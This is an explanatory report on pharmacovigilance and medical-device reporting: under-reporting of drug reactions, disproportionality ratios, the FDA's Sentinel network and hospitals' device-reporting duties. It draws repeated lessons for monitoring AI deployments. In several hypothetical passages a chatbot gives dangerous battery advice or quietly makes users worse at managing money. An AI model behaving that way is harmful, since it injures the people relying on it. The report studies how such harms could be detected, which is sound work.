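Each quarter, the FDA publishes a list of the potential signals of serious risks that it is evaluating. *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says that a drug's appearance on the list doesn't mean it has the risk. The agency may decide that no action is necessary, gather more data, require a change to the label or take the drug off the market. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviews cases from around the world in which regulators took drugs off the market.

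### How many cases never arrive

To measure under-reporting, researchers search intensively for drug reactions in a hospital or general practice and check how many reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported.

The middle half of the studies' estimates put the share of cases that go unreported between 82% and 98%. If the 20 liver reports came from a system that misses 94% of cases, there would be about 333 actual cases. There would be about 111 if it misses 82%, and 1,000 if it misses 98%. An analyst who doesn't know which rate applies can't reliably estimate the number of cases by scaling up the reports.

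In general practice, doctors seem to report serious reactions more reliably than reactions overall. The median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, however, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In 19 studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes studies in which reporting rates differed widely between places. Over six years, Canadian hospitals had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away, and the national programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the cases of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. That centre may not be typical, but its figure suggests that a low reporting rate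 is not inevitable.

Some cases are missed because health professionals don't suspect the drug, and others because they notice a reaction but don't report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a Finnish survey of 132 health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a reaction. Of these, 43 said they would have done so if they had noticed one. Among the 77 who had reported at least once, only about half said they always reported the reactions they became aware of.

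García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals don't report adverse drug reactions (*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, 2023). For each reason, the table gives the number of studies that found it and the average share of respondents in those studies who gave it.

| Reason for not reporting | Studies, out of 65 | Average share of respondents |
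|---|---|---|
| Not knowing how to recognise a reaction, or what to report and where | 56 | 38% |
| Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 55 | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe and their serious effects well known | 30 | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can tell whether the drug was the cause | 22 | 34% |
| No form to hand | 22 | 37% |
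| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 18 | 24% |

These reasons come from surveys, and people may admit to a lack of time more readily than to a lack of interest. Response rates also ranged from 16% to 100%. Still, the reasons were much the same as in the team's 2009 review. Training sessions raise reporting only temporarily, so García-Abeijon and colleagues recommend repeating them.

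### What missing reports and publicity do to the ratio

The PRR can still work despite heavy under-reporting because it compares shares. If the same fraction k of cases is reported for every drug and reaction, liver reports make up ka/(ka + kb) of the drug's reports. The k cancels, as it does for the other drugs.

Publicity is a bigger problem because it can change how often people report one reaction to one drug. Lakhan lists media attention, regulatory warnings and litigation as reasons people report some events more than others. In the table below, the drugs cause the same amount of harm in every row, and only people's readiness to report it changes.

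| What changes | a | b | c | d | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 199,000 | 4.0 |
| Only a tenth as many reports of every kind arrive | 2 | 98 | 100 | 19,900 | 4.0 |
| News about the arthritis drug triples all its reports | 60 | 2,940 | 1,000 | 199,000 | 4.0 |
| A campaign triples liver reports for every drug | 60 | 980 | 3,000 | 199,000 | 3.9 |
| News that the arthritis drug harms the liver triples those reports | 60 | 980 | 1,000 | 199,000 | 11.5 |
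| A scandal brings in 3,000 extra liver reports about another drug | 20 | 980 | 4,000 | 199,000 | 1.0 |

The PRR barely changes when a shift in reporting affects all of a drug's reports or all reports of a reaction. When a news story links the arthritis drug to liver injury, the PRR rises from 4 to about 11.5. A scandal about a competitor lowers the PRR and hides the arthritis drug's problem completely, because liver injury now looks common among the other drugs.

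Even uniform under-reporting, which leaves the PRR unchanged, delays the signal until more patients have been harmed. If only a tenth of the reports arrive, the PRR is still 4 but there are just two cases, one fewer than Evans and colleagues require.

The 40 extra reports that follow the news story may also be genuine. If there were already 333 real cases, the story could have prompted 40 more people to report theirs. An analyst should therefore read the reports rather than discard them, and check when the injuries happened. If most happened before the story broke, people are reporting old cases, and the drug has not become more dangerous.

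### Why reports alone cannot give a rate

Analysts cannot calculate a drug's rate of harm from the database, because it shows neither how many people were harmed nor how many took the drug. Under-reporting lowers the count of people harmed, while duplicates and mistaken suspicions inflate it, all by unknown amounts. The number who took the drug is missing because the reports cover only people who had a problem.

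Lakhan found that Humira, a treatment for arthritis and other immune diseases, had 662,612 reports, more than any other product. This may reflect how many people have taken it, and for how long, more than how safe it is.

Before opening the dashboard, users must accept a disclaimer, quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, that the true frequency of an event "cannot be determined from this reporting system alone". The disclaimer attributes this to possible under-reporting and a lack of information about how often people use a product. It also rules out using the reports alone to compare rates between products or follow a rate over time, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. To estimate rates, the FDA has to search health records, which it does through its Sentinel network.

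Spontaneous reports are also a weak way to find harms that look like everyday illness. A doctor who sees a rare skin reaction a week after a patient starts a new drug will probably suspect the drug. The doctor has no such reason to suspect a drug when a 70-year-old has a heart attack, even if a painkiller such as rofecoxib caused it.

### What would work for AI, and what is missing

Ball and Dal Pan expect reports of individual cases to remain an early warning system for drugs, especially for rare events, and reports could give the same kind of warning about AI. They take few resources to collect, and nobody has to think of a danger in advance, as the bicycle firm must when it chooses words to search for. People might report a new and striking failure, such as a chatbot telling someone to keep charging a swollen battery. If a chatbot made thousands of users slightly worse at managing their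 money, the case would be more like the painkiller, and few of those users would connect the harm to the chatbot.

Reports of AI harms would probably arrive slowly. If staff at the 200 pooled firms missed 94% of cases, the median across drug studies, the 15-day wait for a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations would grow to more than eight months.

Exposure is easier to measure for AI than for drugs, because the companies that host models can count the requests to each version. If they shared those counts, a central body could at least compare reports with total use. Counting only the conversations about batteries would be harder, since someone would have to classify them by topic.

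Disproportionality analysis only works if everyone uses the same categories in the same way, and AI has no equivalent of MedDRA in general use. Suppose eight firms each report a chatbot that gave dangerous advice about a battery. If two file the report under "fire risk", two under "wrong product advice", two under "hallucination" and two under "customer safety", no category has the three cases needed for a signal.

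Reports also need to identify the product precisely, as the lot number and product code do for a drug. For example, 1,600 reports on one developer's model might be spread evenly over four versions, with dangerous battery advice making up 0.5% of reports on other models and on three of the versions, but 2% on the fourth. An analyst who knows the version finds 8 cases among the fourth version's 400 reports, which gives a PRR of 4. If the reports give only the model's name, the analyst finds 14 cases among 1,600, and the PRR is 1.75, too low to count as a signal. The system prompt and connected software can make a similar difference, but the closest field in a drug report is the list of other medicines the patient was taking.

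The people who report drug harms may be the hardest part of the system to copy for AI. Doctors and pharmacists learn about side effects as part of their training, and patients go to them when something is wrong, yet most cases still go unreported. The bicycle firm's support staff have no such training, and many of its customers will never mention the chatbot to them. A "report a problem" button next to each answer would provide the missing form but wouldn't solve either of these problems.

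## The Sentinel network and the search of health records

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Over 80 million people took the drug, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). The case helped persuade Congress that the FDA should search health records for harm rather than only wait for reports. The FDA now does this through Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems.

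### Why doctors' reports were not enough

Many of the people who took rofecoxib were older patients with arthritis, and some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. In APPROVe, a trial that compared rofecoxib with a placebo, heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots occurred in 1.50 per 100 patients a year on the drug and 0.78 on the placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would see one such event about every 16 months, instead of one every two and a half years without the drug. About half of the events would have happened anyway, and the doctor could not tell from a patient's heart attack whether the drug had caused it.

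According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, the FDA had already received a warning in June 2000, in the results of an earlier trial called VIGOR. Heart attacks had occurred in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and at first the second explanation prevailed. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002. APPROVe ruled out the naproxen explanation in September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

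Researchers from the FDA and Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer that also provides care, searched Kaiser's records for the answer. Among members who had filled a prescription for rofecoxib or a similar painkiller between 1999 and 2001, they compared those who later had serious heart disease with those who didn't. The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Questions Merck's Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety* reported a higher risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death at doses above 25 mg a day. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Higher-dose rofecoxib linked to 3x greater risk of acute cardiac events* reported that the risk was about three times that with other painkillers. The researchers also found that naproxen did not protect the heart. The records they used ended in December 2001, almost three years before Merck withdrew the drug, but nobody had a standing arrangement for searching them.

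*Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* describes the public outcry over Vioxx and the law that followed. In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which required the agency to build a national system for finding drug risks in the health data of at least 100 million patients. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008.

### How soon a routine search would have found the harm

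*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested the idea on past insurance claims from nine health plans. Researchers went through the claims in sequence, as if monitoring the drugs at the time, and looked for five harms that doctors already knew about when the study was done. Four of the five produced a signal, after 13 to 39 months.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues did a similar test for rofecoxib alone, using the records of British general practitioners. They compared 3,218 people who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure after starting the drug with 10,745 other rofecoxib users of the same age and sex at the same practices, and checked who had a recent prescription. Over the whole study period, current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped taking the drug more than six months earlier. The drug was on sale in Britain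 for more than five years. With only the first two years of data, the estimated increase in risk was 48%, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out chance. With three years of data, the estimate was 46%, and chance was unlikely to explain it.

The researchers also compared each patient's prescriptions in the three months before the event with the same patient's prescriptions in earlier periods. This method gave a signal after two years, with almost four times the risk. That figure is probably too high because rofecoxib use grew after its launch, so patients were more likely to be taking it in later periods whether or not it did harm. Three years is therefore a safer estimate of when a signal would have appeared.

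In both tests, the researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* warns that good results on established harms may not carry over to routine detection, partly because doctors record a known side effect differently from an emerging one. Searching records also isn't the only way to act sooner. Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009) covers a study that called for a system that makes "full use of all existing evidence".

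### How a Sentinel query works

Most of Sentinel's data are insurance claims, the bills that clinics, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. A claim shows who received which drug or treatment, on what date and for what diagnosis. Claims cover both people who fell ill after taking a drug and people who stayed well, so analysts can calculate a rate of harm, which they cannot do from reports.

*An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes how the insurers and health systems in the network, called data partners, make their data usable together. Each partner converts its records into a common data model, a shared format that lets the same program run on every partner's data. The partner then runs software that checks more than 900 features of the converted data and lists errors for it to correct.

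Suppose the FDA wants to follow up the 20 reports of liver injury in people who took the invented arthritis drug. Its analysts might identify adults with no earlier liver disease who filled a first prescription for the drug, then count those hospitalized with liver injury within 90 days. The Operations Center turns these criteria into a program and sends it to the partners. Each partner runs the program on its own computers, keeps the individual patient records, and returns only summary results, which the Center combines into a report for the FDA. In this example, which uses invented numbers, three insurers reply.

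| Insurer | New users of the drug | Liver injuries expected | Liver injuries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2.0 | 5 |
| B | 18,000 | 1.8 | 4 |
| C | 12,000 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Together | 50,000 | 5.0 | 12 |

No insurer could be confident on its own. Chance alone would produce a count as high as A's about 5% of the time, one as high as B's 11% of the time, and one as high as C's 12% of the time. But if 5 injuries are expected across all three, chance would produce 12 or more only about once in 180 times.

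The expected numbers come from people who started a different arthritis drug, so the result depends heavily on how similar the two groups are. Doctors may have given the new drug mainly to patients who had already tried several others and had less healthy livers. If the right expected number is 8 rather than 5, chance would produce 12 or more injuries about 11% of the time. Analysts use statistical methods to adjust for differences between the groups, but they can adjust only for those that appear in the records.

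The real network is much larger than three insurers. In April 2024 it was collecting new data on 128.7 million people. Its records since 2000 contain 371 million patient identifiers, though someone who has changed insurers may have more than one.

### Why repeated checks need a stricter threshold

New claims arrive all the time, and the FDA would prefer to examine them without waiting years. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* used the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for repeated checks.

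Let c be the number of events found and μ the number expected if the drug is harmless. If events follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly c events is e^(−μ) × μ^c / c!. The test compares this with the probability of c events if the true average were c, which is the average that fits the data best. Dividing the second probability by the first and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

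LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

For 12 liver injuries against 5 expected, the LLR is 12 × ln(2.4) − 7, or about 3.5. Since e^3.5 is about 33, a count of 12 is about 33 times as probable if the drug's true average is 12 as if it is 5. When the observed count c is no higher than the expected count μ, analysts set the LLR to zero because they are looking only for an excess.

If the analysts planned to look just once, when five injuries were expected, they could treat ten or more as a signal, because a harmless drug would reach that count about 3% of the time. Suppose they look four times instead, when 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 injuries are expected. Each time, they use the lowest threshold that a harmless drug would reach less than 5% of the time, which is 4, 6, 8 and then 10 injuries. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 9%, and further checks would raise it more. The bicycle firm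 had the same problem when it checked for dangerous answers every month.

The sequential test solves this by using one higher LLR threshold for every check, set so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole plan is 5%. If the analysts plan to check continuously until ten injuries are expected, the threshold is about 3.47, and the arthritis drug, with 12 injuries against 5 expected, only just exceeds it. If they plan to continue until 20 are expected, the threshold is about 3.63, and the same 12 injuries would not be enough. They therefore have to fix the plan before they see the data. The higher threshold also delays the alarm. When five injuries are expected, the drug counts as a signal only after 12 patients are harmed, instead of 10.

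The FDA has added sequential checks to Sentinel's standard tools and tried them out on COVID-19 treatments, according to the Sentinel Operations Center.

### What the FDA has gained from Sentinel

In December 2025 the FDA told drug companies that it had completed 784 Sentinel analyses since 2016. The minutes, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), list 12 labelling changes (about one for every 65 analyses), four safety communications and one product withdrawal among the results.

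The ratio makes Sentinel look less productive than it is, because many analyses are not tests for harm. Between 2022 and 2024, well over half of the FDA's uses of Sentinel's tools were for descriptive work, such as counting how many people take a drug or how often a disease occurs. Reassuring results are also useful, and in 17 studies over those three years, the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. One concerned serious infections in people taking ustekinumab for Crohn's disease, and the FDA decided the existing label was adequate. Sentinel data also contributed to the FDA's decision to end a special safety programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, that required doctors to document regular blood tests.

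Sentinel seems to work best when someone already suspects a problem. In one case, FDA staff came across a published report of a baby whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low after treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug that doctors also use for some birthmarks. They used Sentinel to find out how many children took such drugs and how often the problem occurred. The results, together with reports and poison-centre data, led the FDA to change the labels of the whole class of drugs.

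The FDA can also search without a particular harm in mind. A program called TreeScan arranges diagnoses in a tree, with specific conditions grouped under broader ones, and looks for any branch with more cases than expected. For semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, it picked out nausea, diarrhoea and constipation, all known side effects. The FDA has run such searches on eight products. Two of them produced alerts that it investigated as possible new safety signals, and it closed both investigations at the first stage. As with the PRR, finding known side effects suggests that the method works, but it has not yet led the FDA to confirm a harm that nobody suspected. Each pilot drug needed at least 25,000 new users, so such a search has to wait until a drug is widely used.

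It is also unclear whether the 2007 law made regulators act sooner. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, followed 560 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. For drugs with a safety action within five years of approval, such as a new boxed warning or a withdrawal, the median wait fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. Across all the drugs, though, the difference in the time to a first action was not statistically significant. The law also gave the FDA new powers to demand studies from companies, so the shorter wait can't be credited to Sentinel alone.

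### Questions that insurance claims cannot answer

Before requiring a manufacturer to study a serious risk after approval, the FDA must decide that neither reports nor Sentinel would be sufficient. When Sentinel is sufficient, the FDA does the study itself, so better public data shift work from the company to the regulator.

Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA judged Sentinel insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, or 59.6%, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report that the FDA had closed 54 of the other 133 with a decision. The FDA generally records such judgements when considering whether to require a study, usually as it approves a drug, so the 59.6% doesn't apply to every question somebody might use Sentinel to answer.

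The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons for the judgements made from 2022 to 2024, except those about unexpected harm in pregnancy. Some concerns had more than one reason.

| Why Sentinel was insufficient | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| No structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes that don't capture the condition well enough | 43 |
| No tested method of identifying the condition from codes | 25 |
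| Information found only in free text, such as doctors' notes | 25 |
| Patients not followed for long enough, a common problem with cancer | 25 |
| No link to another necessary source, such as death records | 21 |
| No record of medicines bought without a prescription | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

Only three safety concerns went unassessed because there were too few patients. Pooling claims from many insurers has largely solved that problem, but it can't supply information that the claims lack, such as blood test results.

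Sentinel can still miss some heart attacks, because someone who dies of one at home may never have a hospital bill for it. It could not adequately assess four safety concerns because it had no data on cause of death, and three of the four involved major cardiovascular events. In 2024, Sentinel linked its data from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, to the national death index, which should help.

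The FDA has also assembled insurance claims linked to electronic health records for more than 25 million people. The records include laboratory results and some doctors' notes. At a meeting on 10 December 2025, the FDA told companies that this work had shown that many of the gaps could be closed. But the more detailed data covers a smaller population, so rare harms take longer to appear.

### What Sentinel costs and who pays

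The FDA has a contract with Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, a health insurer, to keep the present system running. It is worth up to $31.7 million over 18 months from March 2026, according to HigherGov (2026), a website that tracks government contracts. That is about $21 million a year, or 16 cents for each person on whom Sentinel is collecting new data. The figure excludes the FDA's own staff and most of the cost of creating the records, which clinics and insurers need anyway to settle bills. The FDA has said the ceiling on such contracts can rise, as it did during the pandemic.

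Drug companies pay part of Sentinel's cost through user fees, which they negotiate with the FDA every five years. In the latest talks, the agency asked for enough to maintain Sentinel but not to expand it. The companies replied that fees were meant to supplement public money, not replace it, and asked how much came from each source. The FDA gave them some staffing figures but declined to break the money down by project. The companies also wanted more access to Sentinel's data and more explanation of why the FDA finds Sentinel insufficient for some questions. The FDA said parts of their proposal were not feasible.

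A funder with these interests could try to influence what monitors study, the risk Stein and colleagues raised about industry-funded monitoring of AI. Here the fees go to a public agency that chooses its own questions and publishes its results, but the agency must renegotiate the fees with the companies whose products it monitors. The current fee law expires in September 2027. The FDA published a proposed agreement for the next five years in August 2026, and Congress must pass a new law for the agency to keep collecting fees, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

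In November 2025 the FDA described its plan for Sentinel 3.0, a new version in which its own staff would directly analyse data held on one central platform. It proposed using some of the fee money for ten staff posts to replace contractors. The FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026) adds that a contractor acting as a data broker would license the records from their owners and remove patients' identities, while other contractors would still help with complex studies.

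Analysts with direct access could refine a question without sending a new program to every partner. But insurers would have to let patient-level records leave their own computers, which the present design avoids. The change will take time, and the FDA's *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026) allows for the current arrangement to continue until September 2027.

### What a small clinic contributes

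A two-doctor clinic contributes to Sentinel without doing any monitoring. When a patient comes in with chest pain, the clinic records a diagnosis code and sends the insurer a bill. Nobody there has to suspect that a drug caused the pain, file a report or know any statistics. The insurer converts the records, the Operations Center writes the query and the FDA decides what to do about the result.

British general practices have a similar role in the database that Moslemzadeh and colleagues used, which holds anonymised records of more than 21.5 million patients. Doctors wrote those records to treat people, and researchers used them more than twenty years later to study rofecoxib.

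Of the five monitoring tasks, the clinic does only the record-keeping, which it would do anyway, so most of the causes of under-reporting don't apply. The clinic's bills are useful because patients who fall ill usually come back to a doctor, who records the illness in the same codes that every other clinic uses. A network that searched AI logs could require as little work from small deployers, but only if the logs showed what happened to people after the conversation.

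## Hospitals required to report faulty medical devices

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 requires US hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. These devices range from thermometers to implanted heart valves. To report a harm, a hospital must first notice it, which a clinic doesn't have to do when it bills an insurer. Hospitals' record under the Act is the closest existing test of a legal reporting duty on organisations that use a product somebody else made.

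### What hospitals reported before the law

Device manufacturers have had to report harm to the FDA since 1984, but at first hospitals had no such duty. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked a nationally representative sample of hospitals about ten kinds of device and the most significant problems with them during 1984. Hospital staff described more than 1,100 problems. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), 99% had never reached the FDA, although 9% had involved an injury and 37% could have led to serious injury or death.

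Hospitals told no outside organisation about roughly half of the problems, and they were no more likely to report a problem when a patient had been hurt. They dealt with most problems themselves, often by repairing or replacing a part. That protected their own patients but gave other hospitals no warning. The bicycle firm would do the same if it corrected its chatbot's instructions after a complaint and told nobody.

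### Who has to report what

The Act covers hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient surgery centres, and outpatient diagnostic and treatment centres. Doctors' offices are exempt, so the two-doctor clinic would not have to report. A facility must report when it has information that "reasonably suggests" that a device caused or contributed to the harm, even without proof. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

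Suppose a hospital's infusion pump malfunctions and starts giving a patient too much of a drug. The table is based on the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| What happens | The hospital must tell | The manufacturer must tell |
|---|---|---|
| The patient dies | The FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days | The FDA, within 30 calendar days |
| The patient is seriously injured | The manufacturer, within 10 working days (the FDA only if it doesn't know who made the pump) | The FDA, within 30 calendar days |
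| A nurse stops the pump in time | Nobody | The FDA, within 30 calendar days, if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury |

The deadline for manufacturers falls to five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports.

A hospital reports injuries only to the device's manufacturer, much as a drug distributor can hand its cases to the drug's maker. The manufacturer must then investigate and inform the FDA. The FDA's count of hospital reports therefore understates how much hospitals report, because an injury that a hospital handles correctly reaches the agency as a manufacturer's report.

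### What the duty produced

Before the Act took effect, the Congressional Budget Office expected it to bring the FDA about 40,000 extra reports a year. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that facilities sent an average of about 3,200 a year from 1992 to 1995. The Act didn't require at least 57% of those, such as injury reports that should have gone only to the manufacturer.

Deaths allow a fairer comparison because facilities must report them directly to the FDA. Over the same four years, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths and facilities reported 978. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because manufacturers then had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they believed their device was not to blame. A hospital could leave a death unreported if it decided that the device had played no part. But the FDA's 1993 analysis found "obviously gross underreporting or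 misunderstanding" by facilities.

The Act may also have prompted hospitals to tell manufacturers about injuries, which these counts don't show. Manufacturers' reports rose from about 19,000 a year in 1987–1990 to more than 70,000 a year in 1991–1994. GAO couldn't work out how much of the increase came from hospitals, because the FDA did not then ask manufacturers where they had heard about each case. Part of the increase may also have come from silicone breast implants, which accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports from 1992 to 1994.

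In 2009 the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reviewed the system. HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009) reports that facilities sent 39% of their 2007 reports to the FDA late, and that the agency rarely did anything about late reporting. At least 526 facilities should have sent a yearly summary for 2006, but the FDA could provide only 220, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*. The Inspector General recommended more outreach to facilities and an end to the yearly summaries.

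The FDA also failed to read many of the reports it received. It assigned only a tenth of malfunction reports to an analyst, and analysts read fewer than a third of those within 30 days. Shapiro (2010), in *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform*, concluded that manufacturers had spent billions of dollars on reporting "for little purpose" and proposed that they stop reporting malfunctions. That probably goes too far, since the Inspector General found only that there was no record of systematic use, not that the FDA never used the reports.

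Some reports did matter. GAO describes a case in which a dialysis nurse reported that eight patients had fallen ill during treatment, three of whom died. Investigators found that aluminium from a pump had leached into the dialysis solution, and in 1992 the FDA issued a safety alert. The FDA also linked a quarter of its device recalls between 1985 and 1995 to reports.

### The inspections of 2015 and 2016

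In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals to see whether they were meeting their reporting duty. According to RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA chose hospitals with known cases of uterine cancer spread by morcellators, which cut up tissue during surgery, or of infections spread by contaminated duodenoscopes, which doctors pass through the mouth into the gut. The FDA had received no reports of these cases from the hospitals. It cited 15 of the 17 for deficiencies (Squire Patton Boggs, *FDA Working to Enforce Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Hospitals*, 2016).

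The FDA picked hospitals where it already suspected a failure, so 15 out of 17 is not an estimate for the whole country. But Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, thought these hospitals were typical and spoke of "limited to no reporting", according to Insurance Journal's *FDA Cites Hospitals for Under-Reporting of Injuries from Medical Devices* (2016). He also said that the agency had not enforced the universal reporting duty in the past, as Sanborn reported at the time. The investigators called the inspections a new effort, according to Moonan's *User Facility MDR Inspections* (2016), although the duty was by then 24 years old.

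The FDA decided to work with hospitals on the problem. It asked whether to keep hospitals' duty to report, change it or replace it with software that searches electronic health records, according to Hospital Network (2016). Citeline's *Hospitals Prefer Existing Mechanisms To Report Device Safety Issues, Says AHA* describes both hospitals and manufacturers as reluctant to change the arrangements.

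Hospitals must still report faulty devices, with the same 10-day deadline. The FDA now requires the summaries once a year instead of twice, and its 2014 rule, *Medical Device Reporting*, made electronic filing compulsory for manufacturers but optional for hospitals. The 2026 merger of the FDA's databases affects where the agency keeps the reports.

Facilities now supply about 0.5% of the reports in the US device database, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. Medical institutions in Israel supply 3.3% to 8.6% of reports there. The US share was around 3% in the early 1990s, but its fall doesn't prove that hospitals report less, because the share also depends on how much manufacturers report. Manufacturers' reports reached 3.1 million in 2022, according to *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database*, and most manufacturers' reports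 concern malfunctions, which hospitals don't have to report.

Hospital reports would be useful even if manufacturers reported everything they knew. *Understanding Variation Among Medical Device Reporting Sources* found that facilities and manufacturers differ in which devices they report on and in what they think went wrong.

### Why hospital staff did not report

Hospital staff often didn't report device problems for the same reasons that doctors give for not reporting drug reactions, but some reasons were specific to devices. A nurse whose patient develops an infection may not suspect the catheter, and the patient's record often doesn't show which model the hospital used. *Ensuring the Safety of Marketed Medical Devices* (2006), a report by the FDA's device centre, CDRH, describes a study that looked for device-related harm in one hospital in three ways. Staff reported 1.6 events per 1,000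 patients discharged, while automatic flags in computerised records picked out 27.7 and the diagnosis codes used for billing picked out 64.6.

About 55% of the coded events were the reason for the patient's admission, so they had probably happened elsewhere. Even without them, the codes showed about 18 times as many events as the staff reported. Some would not have been serious enough for the Act to apply. Still, staff did not report most of the events, so nobody had to decide whether to inform the manufacturer or the FDA about them.

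Many facilities also didn't know about the law. In 1992 the FDA mailed its draft rules to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals, but only 46% of the 468 facilities surveyed in three states the following year knew of the requirements. FDA officials suspected that facilities had lost the guidance or thrown it away, and that new staff had never seen it.

Fear of blame was strongest when staff might have made a mistake. If a nurse misreads a confusing display and sets the infusion pump too high, the hospital may treat the event as the nurse's error and see no reason to report the pump. The manufacturer then never learns that its display misleads people. Hospitals also feared lawsuits, and worried that a near-miss report could later be used as evidence that they had known about a danger. A firm that wrote the instructions for its own chatbot would have similar reasons not to report a bad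 answer.

Hospital staff told the FDA's contractor that ten days was too little time to get an autopsy result or test a device. They could have sent a preliminary report and completed it later, but that meant more work. They also rarely heard what became of a report, and described the system as a "black hole". GAO examined 30 cases that began with a facility's report and found that 29 of the files contained neither a final cause nor a correction.

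### What trained hospitals report

In 1997 Congress told the FDA to move towards having a smaller group of facilities report. The agency was already preparing a trial called DEVICENET, with 17 hospitals and six nursing homes. The FDA's *Final Report of a Study to Evaluate the Feasibility and Effectiveness* (1999) explains how the trial worked. A contractor trained a coordinator in each facility, helped with forms and sent a newsletter every two months about the reports and what the FDA had done. The contractor removed the facility's name from each report, set no deadline for reporting and also asked for reports of near misses.

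In a year, the hospitals sent 315 reports, an average of 18.5 each. If all of the roughly 5,500 US hospitals had reported at the same rate, they would have sent more than 100,000. The FDA received about 5,000 that year from health facilities of every kind.

The comparison overstates the trial's effect. The hospitals were volunteers, and one of them sent 174 of the reports, so the other 16 averaged fewer than nine each. Only 44 reports clearly described events that the law required a facility to report. At that rate, 5,500 hospitals would send about 14,000 such reports, many of which should go to the manufacturer and not the FDA. Training and feedback probably increased reporting, but by much less than twentyfold.

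The six small hospitals sent only 12 reports between them, not counting any sent anonymously, and the nursing homes sent none. Nursing-home staff tended to believe that device problems didn't happen there. They had less clinical training than hospital staff and wanted to avoid their regulators' attention. The person in charge of reporting was often the director of nursing, who had plenty of other work.

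The trial also showed that the law required the wrong reports. FDA nurses rated 113 of the 315 reports as urgent, but the law clearly required only 19 of those. Many of the compulsory reports described problems the agency already knew about, while some of the near misses were new to it.

The FDA turned the trial into a permanent network, MedSun, in 2002, while still requiring all hospitals to report. According to the FDA's *MedSun*, staff follow up each problem with the facility and publish the lessons without naming the facility. Hospital engineers interviewed for 24x7's *From the Biomed's Mouth to the FDA's Ears* valued the detailed replies, which they did not get for ordinary reports. MedSun had about 350 members by mid-2005, and FDA (2026) puts the number at over 300, so it has not grown in two decades.

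A network of that size can explain a problem well but may be slow to find a rare one. Even if all 300 members were hospitals, they would make up only about one in 18 of the 5,500. If a fault harmed patients in 20 hospitals a year, on average about one of them would be in the network.

### What this means for a duty on AI deployers

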